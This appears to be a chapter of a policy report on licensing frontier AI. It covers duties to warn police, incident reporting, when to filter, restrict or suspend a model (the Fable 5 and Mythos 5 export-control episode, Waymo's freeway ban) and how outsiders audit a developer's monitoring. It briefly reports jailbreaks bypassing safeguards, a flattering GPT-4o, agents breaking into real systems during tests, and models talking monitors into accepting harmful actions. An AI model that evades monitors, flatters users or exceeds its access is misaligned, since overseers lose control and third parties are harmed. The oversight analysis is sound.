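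By February 26, under pressure from the Canadian government, OpenAI said it had since changed its rules and would have sent the original messages to the police under the new ones. It also promised further steps, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). Outsiders can't easily test OpenAI's claim about the new rules. Its public commitment on community safety still refers to an imminent and credible risk, so much depends on how staff interpret those words.

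Detection worked in this case. Software flagged one account out of hundreds of millions, and people reviewed it. The failures came afterward, in the decision about whether to notify the police and in a ban she could get around. Closing the account may even have removed OpenAI's best way to see what she did next.

It is much harder to say whether a referral would have saved anyone. The police might have visited and found nothing they could act on. The reviewers also saw her account among an unknown number of others with violent messages, and most of those users have presumably never shot anyone.

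Reporting laws like those in the table would not have helped in June 2025, even if all had been in force, because they apply once a model has contributed to harm or behaved dangerously itself, and neither had happened yet. Requiring a company to warn the police about a user takes a separate rule.

### A duty to warn

Therapists have worked under such a rule for decades. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A therapist knows the patient and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. The imaginary service has 100 million weekly users, so even a low error rate would send the police to many innocent people.

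Suppose 20 of a model's 100 million users plan a serious attack each year and describe it to the model. With a low threshold for reporting users to the police, the company might report 16 of them, along with one in every 100,000 innocent users, or 1,000 people. Fewer than 2 percent of the people reported would be dangerous. With a strict threshold, it might report 50 people, 5 of them dangerous, and miss the other 15 attackers. The low threshold would therefore catch 11 more attackers but also send the police after 955 more innocent people. These numbers are invented, but any real policy involves the same tradeoff.

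Many people would accept that exchange if it prevented even one mass shooting. The innocent people reported to the police would include novelists, teenagers with a dark sense of humor, and patients whose violent thoughts frighten them because they don't want to act on them. An armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can end in a death. Other people would learn to keep such thoughts to themselves, so the chatbot couldn't calm them down or point them to help. The police might also start ignoring referrals if 98 percent of them were wrong.

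The case for a duty to warn is strongest for accounts that people have already reviewed, like the one in Tumbler Ridge. Reviewers can discard most of the fiction and jokes, so a legal duty at that stage would produce far fewer false referrals than one that applied to every flag. The law could require an independent specialist in threat assessment to decide within a day when reviewers disagree. The specialist could describe a case to the police without naming the user and ask whether they want to know more. If the police said no, the company would record the reasons. It could then leave the account open and watch it closely if a ban would only push the user to another account.

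Liability needs care because the company's lawyers will tell it to report everybody if it can be sued only for failing to warn, and to stay silent if it can be sued only for false referrals. A law could protect referrals made in good faith and have the authority review a sample of cases, including those the company didn't refer. The police could tell the authority how many referrals turned out to be serious, and after a year or two it would have data for setting the threshold for referral.

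### Confidential reports and public ones

Developers will write more openly about their mistakes if competitors, reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers can't read what they write. Aviation's confidential programs are based on the same idea. Some secrecy is also necessary because a detailed account of how someone got around a biological weapons filter would help the next person to try it, and because victims' conversations should stay private.

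All three state laws keep incident reports largely out of public view by exempting them from public records laws. California may pass reports to lawmakers, the governor and other agencies, though possibly with trade secrets removed, as CalMatters (2025) reported. The public gets at most a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

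As a result, nobody outside government can tell how many incident reports California received in the law's first eleven months. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required reports, shows no summary filed yet. When the number appears, it may well be zero or close to it even if frontier models have done harm, because the definition leaves out almost everything short of a catastrophe.

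Reports are also much harder to anonymize for AI than for aviation. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and readers can identify the company from a summary that mentions a chatbot with 900 million weekly users. An authority that wants to keep developers anonymous will therefore have to remove so much detail that outsiders learn very little.

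The argument that confidentiality encourages candor is weaker for reports that the law requires. Pilots' reports are voluntary, whereas a developer that hides a reportable death breaks the law. Confidentiality still affects how much detail the developer volunteers and whether it reports doubtful cases, of which there will be many because the definitions are so unsettled. The European Commission has tried to reassure companies by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

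Sharing reports among officials would make developers only slightly less candid. Narayan suggests that New York could, without a new law, use an existing platform for financial regulators to give other states secure access to its confidential reports. States would then not have to learn about the same failure separately, though this would not help researchers or other developers.

A license could set different rules for disclosing incidents to other developers and to the public. Within days, the authority would send other developers a technical warning, without the company's name, so they could check their own models for the same weakness. It would keep near misses confidential and publish only regular totals. For a death or a major break-in, it would publish an account that named the company but left out the victim's identity and any instructions an attacker could reuse. The account would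 come out once the developer had fixed the problem, or after 90 days at the latest. Companies would dislike the deadline, but without one they could keep an incident secret by never finishing the repair.

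## Deciding whether to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

An alarm usually reaches the developer before anyone understands what caused it. The developer can keep monitoring, make repairs, or withdraw the model from some or all users. A license should specify in advance which of these steps the developer must take on its own, which the authority can order, and how much evidence each requires.

### Corrective actions, from mild to severe

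The times in the table are rough estimates for a hosted model whose developer has prepared for each step.

| Action | Speed | Main side effects | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | Hours | Any real harm continues, and staff read more private conversations | See whether a larger sample confirms or rules out the rise |
| Change a filter | Hours to days | The filter blocks some harmless requests | Repeat the original attack in many new wordings, and count the harmless requests blocked |
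| Remove a feature or a group of users | Minutes to hours | Honest users lose access, and attackers may open new accounts | Try to reach the feature from old and new accounts |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | Old faults come back, and products built on the newer version may break | Run the plan's tests on the restored version |
| Suspend the model | Hours | Everyone loses it, including hospitals and security teams | Send test requests through every app and cloud service that offers it |
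| Revoke the license | Weeks or months, after a hearing | Businesses have to rebuild their products on another model | Repeat the checks for suspension, and make sure the same model doesn't return under a new name |

When an alarm may well be false, it makes sense to monitor the model more closely before acting. The developer could enlarge its weekly sample from one million conversations to 10 million, which would almost certainly reveal whether the rate of harm had doubled. But if the alarm is real, people get hurt during the extra week, so the developer should set a date by which it will either act or close the case.

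A tighter filter is often the quickest fix, but even a small increase in its error rate can block many harmless conversations. If it wrongly blocks one more conversation in 1,000, a service with 50 million conversations a day turns away 50,000 more of them. The developer can reduce the disruption by passing blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them.

Removing a feature does less damage than suspending the whole model, but the developer needs to have already built a way to turn off that feature alone. The worked plan limits code-running tools to verified security professionals if the hacking rate stays high. A developer that has never verified anyone's profession can't set up that check in a day, so it would have to remove the tools for everyone.

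Returning to an earlier version helps only if an update introduced the fault, as when GPT-4o became too flattering. A developer can't do this with a newly released model that has no earlier version.

A fall in the indicator after the developer acts is weak evidence that the action worked. Suppose the true rate of harm stayed the same, but chance pushed the weekly count from its usual 10 to the alarm level of 16. The count will probably return to about 10 the next week whatever the developer does, so a useless filter would appear to have cut harm by more than a third. The developer needs to test the repair directly, preferably with attacks written by people who didn't design the repair.

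### A rule for acting on a suspicion

Finding the cause of a fault can take weeks, and the harm continues in the meantime. A simple rule for acting sooner compares the harm that a step would prevent with the harm it would cause, both counted in severe harms per day:

net benefit = (chance that the signal is real × harms prevented if it is) − harms caused by the interruption

Suppose the signal has a 20 percent chance of being real, and that if it is, suspending the model would prevent 50 severe harms a day, such as deaths or injuries that put someone in the hospital. Suspension would then prevent an expected 10 severe harms a day. Suppose it would also cause 5 a day, perhaps because clinics would lose a tool that catches dangerous prescriptions. Suspending the model is still better than doing nothing, because the expected result is 5 fewer severe harms a day.

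A restriction may be better still. If removing one tool provides 80 percent of the protection of withdrawal and causes 10 percent of the harm, it prevents an expected 8 harms a day and causes 0.5, a net reduction of 7.5 a day. All these numbers are assumptions, and the best choice changes as investigators learn more.

| Chance that the signal is real | Net benefit of restricting | Net benefit of suspending |
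|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.1 | −4.5 |
| 5% | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 20% | 7.5 | 5 |
| 60% | 23.5 | 25 |

With these numbers, the restriction is worthwhile once the chance exceeds 1.25 percent, and suspension is better only above 45 percent. The developer could therefore remove the tool on the first day, keep investigating, and suspend the model if the evidence gets much stronger. It should repeat the calculation daily, because the consequences of each option change too. For example, a clinic may manage for a day without the model but struggle after a week.

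### Where the estimates come from and how they mislead

The developer can estimate the chance that a signal is real from the record of past alarms. The weekly alarm at 16 cases usually catches a doubling, but it also sounds in about 5 percent of normal weeks. If a real doubling begins about once in 70 weeks, only one alarm in five is real. Misreading the 5 percent figure as a 95 percent chance that an alarm is real would make suspension look far better than it is. A new model has no record of alarms, so the developer would have to use its predecessor's.

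To estimate the harm that suspending a model would prevent, the developer can multiply the number of harmful conversations by the share that lead to injury, then subtract the harm that people could still do without the model. Some users will switch to another model. If a hacker can get the same help elsewhere within a minute, the suspension prevents almost none of the harm.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale for scoring jailbreaks that would help with this decision. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A shared scale would let an authority compare findings across companies, though a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models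 has a reason to score them low.

Harm from the interruption is the hardest part to see, because nobody files an incident report when a prescription error goes unnoticed because a model was suspended. The developer could study past outages and ask deployers, before release, which of their services would endanger people if the model became unavailable. The developer will probably still exaggerate this harm, because it also loses revenue, and officials may underrate it, because the public is more likely to blame them for an attack than for an outage.

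A single best guess also hides how much the answer can vary. If suspension would prevent only 5 severe harms a day instead of 50, it would produce a net loss of 4 a day, while the restriction would still produce a net benefit of 0.3. A step that works tolerably well across the plausible range is usually safer than one that is best for a single guess. The FAA's decision to keep the 737 MAX flying relied on a single guess about pilots.

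The rule works badly for catastrophic risks. A one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths counts as 100 expected deaths, enough to justify almost any interruption. But nobody can reliably tell a one-in-10,000 chance from a one-in-10-million chance. For these risks, the authority should also require concrete evidence, such as a demonstration that the model gives dangerous help that other models don't.

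### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organizations for defending computer systems. Three days later, neither version was available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

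Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order under export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers behind it. The department can put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can tell a particular company that it needs a license for certain exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk as his reason and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power over emerging technologies before.

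Researchers at Amazon had set off the episode by finding a way around Fable's safeguards. The main dispute is over how serious the bypass was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic said the technique had only led Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It also said that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code.

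The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had responded. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and another source said it had dismissed the government's first concerns. A source close to Anthropic said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, which would mean the government reversed its approval after three days.

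Customers had almost no warning. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order cancelled. The suspension also cut off security teams that were using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Access returned in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, which Anthropic described as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos again. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and sent blocked requests to an older model. It also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts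 Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable became available again the next day.

### Was the suspension justified?

The legal case for the order was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that users receive the model's answers but never its weights or code. The Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions, which Mayer Brown cites, that remote access to software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Even so, the order relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, which is an odd basis for cutting off all foreigners.

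A suspension can be sensible even if officials used the wrong law. Under the decision rule, this suspension was worthwhile only if Fable was giving attackers help that they couldn't get elsewhere. If the bypass gave attackers access to Mythos's abilities, a few days offline might have prevented serious attacks, since Anthropic says that Mythos is better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. If weaker models could do the same things, the suspension prevented very little.

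The public evidence favors Anthropic on this point, though the company had a large financial interest in the answer. Anthropic named the models it had tested. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks", but S&P Global (2026) reports no test results from the hearing. Kessler also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

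The pressure produced a better filter in less than three weeks, but a milder order could probably have done the same. Under a license with graded corrective actions, the authority could have told Anthropic to block all security work on Fable, but no other uses, until the new filter was ready.

### California's freeway ban on Waymo

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed a more limited restriction on Waymo, a robotaxi company that already had state permits to carry passengers and test cars without drivers. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state but let them continue on surface streets, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

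Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes a separate incident in which one car seemed to try to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV acted on these near misses. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zone and no cars collided.

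The same fault had appeared before. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide after similar incidents in May and later recalled thousands of cars, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It updated its software and returned to freeways in late July, but by November its cars were driving into construction zones again.

By the rule of three, a company would need about three months without an incident just to show that a fault that used to cause one a month had become rarer. A regulator can find out sooner by staging the dangerous situation many times on a closed road. The DMV says it will lift the ban only when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

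Waymo filed two federal recalls within days after the ban became public. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still developing a remedy. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo had already updated the software for that problem. Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets, where California's order did not apply.

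Unlike the Commerce Department, the DMV acted under a permit, described the incidents publicly, and explained what Waymo had to prove. Its restriction also matched the hazard, so Waymo could keep providing more than half a million rides a week. But the DMV waited six days after imposing the ban to announce it, and the ban has no end date.

AI developers can prepare some clear boundaries, such as a switch that stops the model from operating industrial equipment. California has a similar arrangement for driverless cars. Sierra Daily News reports that local emergency officials can declare a temporary no-entry zone, and any driverless car already inside must leave. Dangerous conversations are harder to block than a freeway marked on a map, because a request to find a software flaw may come from an attacker or from the engineer who wants to fix it.

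### Keeping the power to suspend out of politics

An official who can switch off a model can use that power to punish its developer. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could block one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It accepts that the June controls may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to make any such power temporary and subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

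A separate dispute between Anthropic and the government shows that the danger is real. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026, the government declared the company a risk to military supply chains and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that these actions were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

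Anthropic suggests that an agency could be allowed to act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or a risk report that finds a significant danger, and never on its own view of the risk. This would make political misuse harder. But a danger that first appears in live use may not be in any report yet, so the agency might be unable to act as it grows. A license could also let the agency act when an indicator in the developer's approved monitoring plan crosses its action threshold, since that would be equally hard to invent.

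Time limits on restrictions would force the government to justify keeping them. Under Anthropic's framework, the government could issue provisional orders against imminent catastrophic risks, but they would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. With a 14-day limit, the June controls would have ended on June 26 unless the government had persuaded a judge to uphold them. A developer might delay repairs until the order expired, so the judge should be able to extend it if the danger remains.

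Ordinary court review is too slow for disputes over restricting or withdrawing a model. The controls ended a week after Legion sued. In the supply chain dispute, the California court took about six months to reach its final ruling, although it had temporarily blocked the government's actions. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A licensing law would need judges who can hear a case within days, with technical advisers who work for neither side.

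Equal treatment is the easiest safeguard to test. Before suspending a model because of a jailbreak, the authority could try the same attack on competing models. If several models give the same help, the authority should restrict all of them or none. In June, this test would have checked Anthropic's central claim within a day or two, and publishing the result would have made favoritism much harder to hide.

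### How much delay the safeguards can cost

Each of these protections takes time. In the worked example, holding two days of hearings before removing the tool would allow an expected 15 severe harms. Even an hour's delay may be too long if an attack is already under way.

A license could therefore let the authority take milder steps with less process. The authority could order a tighter filter or the removal of one tool immediately and hear objections afterward. It could also suspend a whole model immediately, but only for 72 hours and with written reasons. It would need a judge's approval to keep the model offline longer. Officials may be tempted to label ordinary cases emergencies, so the authority should publish every emergency order and whether the evidence later supported it.

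The developer should normally get a chance to respond first, even if it has only an hour. In the supply chain case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had misunderstood the technology. The government feared that Anthropic could switch off or alter models the military was already using. The company had no technical means to do this, and could easily have explained that if asked. The court said that the government can act without notice in a genuine emergency, but that a general appeal to national security is not enough.

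Formal safeguards don't apply when officials pressure a company informally. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for releasing models. A company that hears this may delay a release without being ordered to, which leaves a court no order to review. The licensing law should at least require officials to put informal requests in writing and report them to Congress.

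### Copies that nobody can recall

An authority cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. It can order the developer to remove the official download, ask other websites to delete their copies, and warn businesses that use the model. Those steps reduce the number of new users.

Withdrawal is then hard to justify under the decision rule. Most of the people who comply will be honest users, so withdrawal causes nearly as much disruption as before but prevents much less harm. The authority may do more good by warning likely victims and helping them fix the weaknesses the model can exploit.

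A developer could postpone this problem by offering a new model only on its own servers for, say, six months. If monitoring found a serious fault in that time, the developer could still fix or withdraw the model. The authority would also have some evidence from real use before deciding whether to allow a release that nobody can undo.

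## Checking that the company's monitoring works

Almost all the evidence an authority would act on, from the weekly count of assisted attacks to the proof that a repair worked, comes from the developer. The developer holds the conversations, pays the people who search them, and loses revenue if they find something serious. This conflict of interest can distort the results even if the developer doesn't lie. For example, if a manager leaves two reviewers' jobs unfilled, the company will find less harm.

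In the worked plan, the developer must act when the model helps with 4 network attacks per 10 million conversations. If the true rate is 6, the monitoring catches 60 percent of cases, and the developer doesn't correct for the cases it misses, the developer will report a rate of 3.6 and take no action. The authority therefore needs someone other than the developer to find out how much the monitoring misses.

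Companies also miss problems when they are trying to be honest. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had to raise its earlier estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### Reviewing the company's documents

The cheapest check is to have an outsider read the developer's safety report and judge whether the evidence supports its conclusions. A careful reader can catch a lot. METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covered automated research. The report relied partly on an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still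 agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

A reviewer can also ask for information that isn't in the report. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, received 110 pages of extra material for its review of another part of the February report, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months.

Even so, the reviewer mostly sees what the company chose to write down. For its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version. Under a license, a document reviewer could check whether the developer had changed a definition or missed a deadline. But the reviewer could not discover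 that a classifier was failing to flag attacks in Thai if the developer hadn't noticed.

### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

METR reviewed the section of a later Anthropic report that covered whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. For this document review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions at the company's request.

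METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July 15, 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the safeguards and the models' training, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a high risk if there had been one. This is limited reassurance, because models keep getting more capable. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, the company will have to depend on the safeguards, in which METR had less confidence.

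This monitoring covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, not customers' conversations. Anthropic had used a benchmark of "covert capabilities" to argue that its models would struggle to evade the monitoring. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the reviewers thought the benchmark left out important tricks, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models had since used such tricks in real incidents. After reading the internal report's account of past misbehavior and how the monitoring had responded, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They asked Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items and to have people attack the whole monitoring system.

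METR had much more access for its next assessment, published on November 5, but could show readers less of what it had learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't see enough of the evidence to settle this disagreement between METR and Anthropic.

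In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if they rely on private judgments of this kind, and that it is premature to talk of "auditing" while there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A license could partly address this by giving the authority the unredacted assessment. The authority could then ask a second evaluator to check the reasoning without revealing trade secrets to the public.

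### Auditing the logs and interviewing staff

An auditor with access to the logs can choose what to examine. For example, to check whether the company follows its plan, an auditor might draw 50 alarms at random from the past three months and trace when each one sounded, who looked at it and whether they acted within the 24 hours the plan allows. The auditor could then take 50 confirmed break-ins or complaints and check whether the monitoring had detected them, which would show what the plan misses.

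Interviews help fill gaps in the logs. The auditor should speak to reviewers without their managers present and ask about the last alarm they thought was serious. If three reviewers say their team stopped checking one category in March, the auditor can investigate that category next.

Gathering records for an outsider can also lead a company to discover its own mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was assembling transcripts for METR in August when it found a set its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It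 then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

The main obstacle to auditing logs is their volume. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing, three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Semafor reported that they found about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. Working eight hours a day, the three investigators together could have read fewer than three transcripts of that length in full.

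Auditors need software to search the logs. They should bring at least one tool of their own, because if they use only the company's software, they may miss the same things the company missed.

### Planting test cases

An evaluator can test the monitoring directly with planted cases. The evaluator opens accounts that look ordinary, has conversations that the monitoring ought to catch, and counts how many are caught. The staff who handle alarms don't know which cases are planted. For the hacking indicator, the evaluator could ask the model for help breaking into a network that seems to belong to a stranger but belongs to the evaluator.

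Suppose the monitoring catches 60 of 100 planted cases. The detection rate is probably close to 60 percent, but luck affects the result, and the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points

The true detection rate is probably between about 50 and 70 percent. The evaluator would need four times as many cases to halve the margin of error.

The authority can use this range to correct the developer's figures. If the developer has counted 2 assisted attacks per 10 million conversations without allowing for those it missed, the best estimate of the true rate is 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3. The true rate would be 2.9 with a detection rate of 70 percent and 4 with a detection rate of 50 percent. The plan's action threshold is 4, so a developer that appears to be well below the threshold may already have reached it.

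These results apply only to the kinds of case the evaluator planted. Suppose 80 of the 100 cases were simple requests for attack code, and the monitoring caught 56 of them. In the other 20, the evaluator split the task among several accounts, and the monitoring caught 4. The overall detection rate is still 60 percent, but it is 70 percent for simple requests and 20 percent for split ones. Because there were only 20 split cases, the true rate for them could be anywhere from about 8 to 42 percent. Real attackers will move to whichever method works, so the authority should look at the lowest rate as well as the average.

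The evaluator should also record which stage of the monitoring missed each case. For example, the first classifier might have failed to flag 25 of the 40 missed cases, a second classifier wrongly dismissed 10, and human reviewers wrongly closed the other 5. Hiring more reviewers would then help very little, because 35 of the 40 cases never reached one.

The imaginary service expects about 70 assisted attacks a week, so 100 successful planted ones would raise the measured rate from 2 to almost 5 per 10 million and set off the alarm. The evaluator has to tell the authority which cases were planted, so that the developer can later subtract them. A planted conversation about violence could also lead the company to call the police, so one senior person there should know about the test and be able to stop the call without telling the reviewers.

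The test also has to look real. The model might detect an artificial conversation, and the company might recognize an evaluator's payment card. Evaluators can base their test cases on real conversations and buy accounts through intermediaries. They should also write new test cases regularly, since the company could train its classifier to recognize the old ones.

In early 2026, a METR researcher tried something similar on the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. According to METR (2026), the researcher found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, but none seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. The exercise also produced records of agents carrying out hidden attacks, which Anthropic can use to retest its monitoring. Regular planted cases might have exposed the eleven-month classifier gap much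 earlier, if they had included the right kind of request.

### Stationing examiners inside the company

Bank supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks all year because a bank knows more about its own risks than an occasional visitor can learn. Amodei proposed the same arrangement for AI companies in September 2026. The next month, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company computers, a place to work and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

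An examiner who works in the company's office can notice problems that never reach a report. They will probably hear about it if the safety team keeps losing arguments with the product team, or if everyone has learned to ignore an alarm that has been sounding for a week.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can demand the removal of certain kinds of information, such as confidential intellectual property. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR may then say publicly how much access it had.

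Under this arrangement, Anthropic doesn't share customer data with METR, which leaves an important gap in monitoring after release. METR can watch how the company trains its models and supervises its own agents, but it can't search customers' conversations for hackers that a classifier missed. Evaluators can avoid this problem by planting conversations they wrote themselves. A license could also give a few examiners access to samples of real conversations, under the same privacy rules as the company's own investigators.

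Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees.

Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank examiner, whose agency can order the bank to change. METR can only publish and hope that someone acts. But its October criticisms were sharp, and it published them when Anthropic could still have vetoed the review, so their social ties have evidently not silenced it. Friendly relations could still soften its judgments over several years. Bank supervisors try to prevent this by rotating their examiners, which is harder in AI because so few people can do the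 job.

### Who should do the checking

A government agency, licensed private evaluators or an industry body could carry out any of these checks.

| Who checks | Main advantage | Main weakness | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Can demand records and act on what it finds | Struggles to match company salaries, and politicians may interfere | The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies |
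| Licensed private evaluators | Can hire quickly and specialize | Companies may choose the most lenient | Anthropic's framework, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act all rely on outside evaluators |
| Industry body under federal oversight | Has industry's money and can use one set of tests for everyone | Depends on the few companies it judges | Hassabis, with support from Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella |

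A government agency is best suited to checking a company's monitoring when the work requires legal power or secret information. An agency can compel a developer to open its logs and can compare what it finds with classified intelligence. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, Ziosi and the other contributors favor a version of this called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify their claims. The usual objection is that governments lack the expertise, although Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has built a team that tests frontier models.

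The industry body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees US brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, which examines them and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version on July 14, 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he says industry would supply most of the money so that the body could afford top researchers and enough computing power. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI.

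At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months, and eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. The proposal covers the period after release in much less detail, stating only that developers would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities.

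The idea quickly won support. Altman and Nadella were among those who praised it (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*), and Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a plan based on FINRA, with the SEC in charge. The SEC has little experience with AI, but Fortune (2026) points out that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to bodies like FINRA and oversee them.

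FINRA oversees roughly 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without endangering its budget. An AI body would have perhaps six large members. If they paid equal shares, each would know that expelling it would cost the body a sixth of its income.

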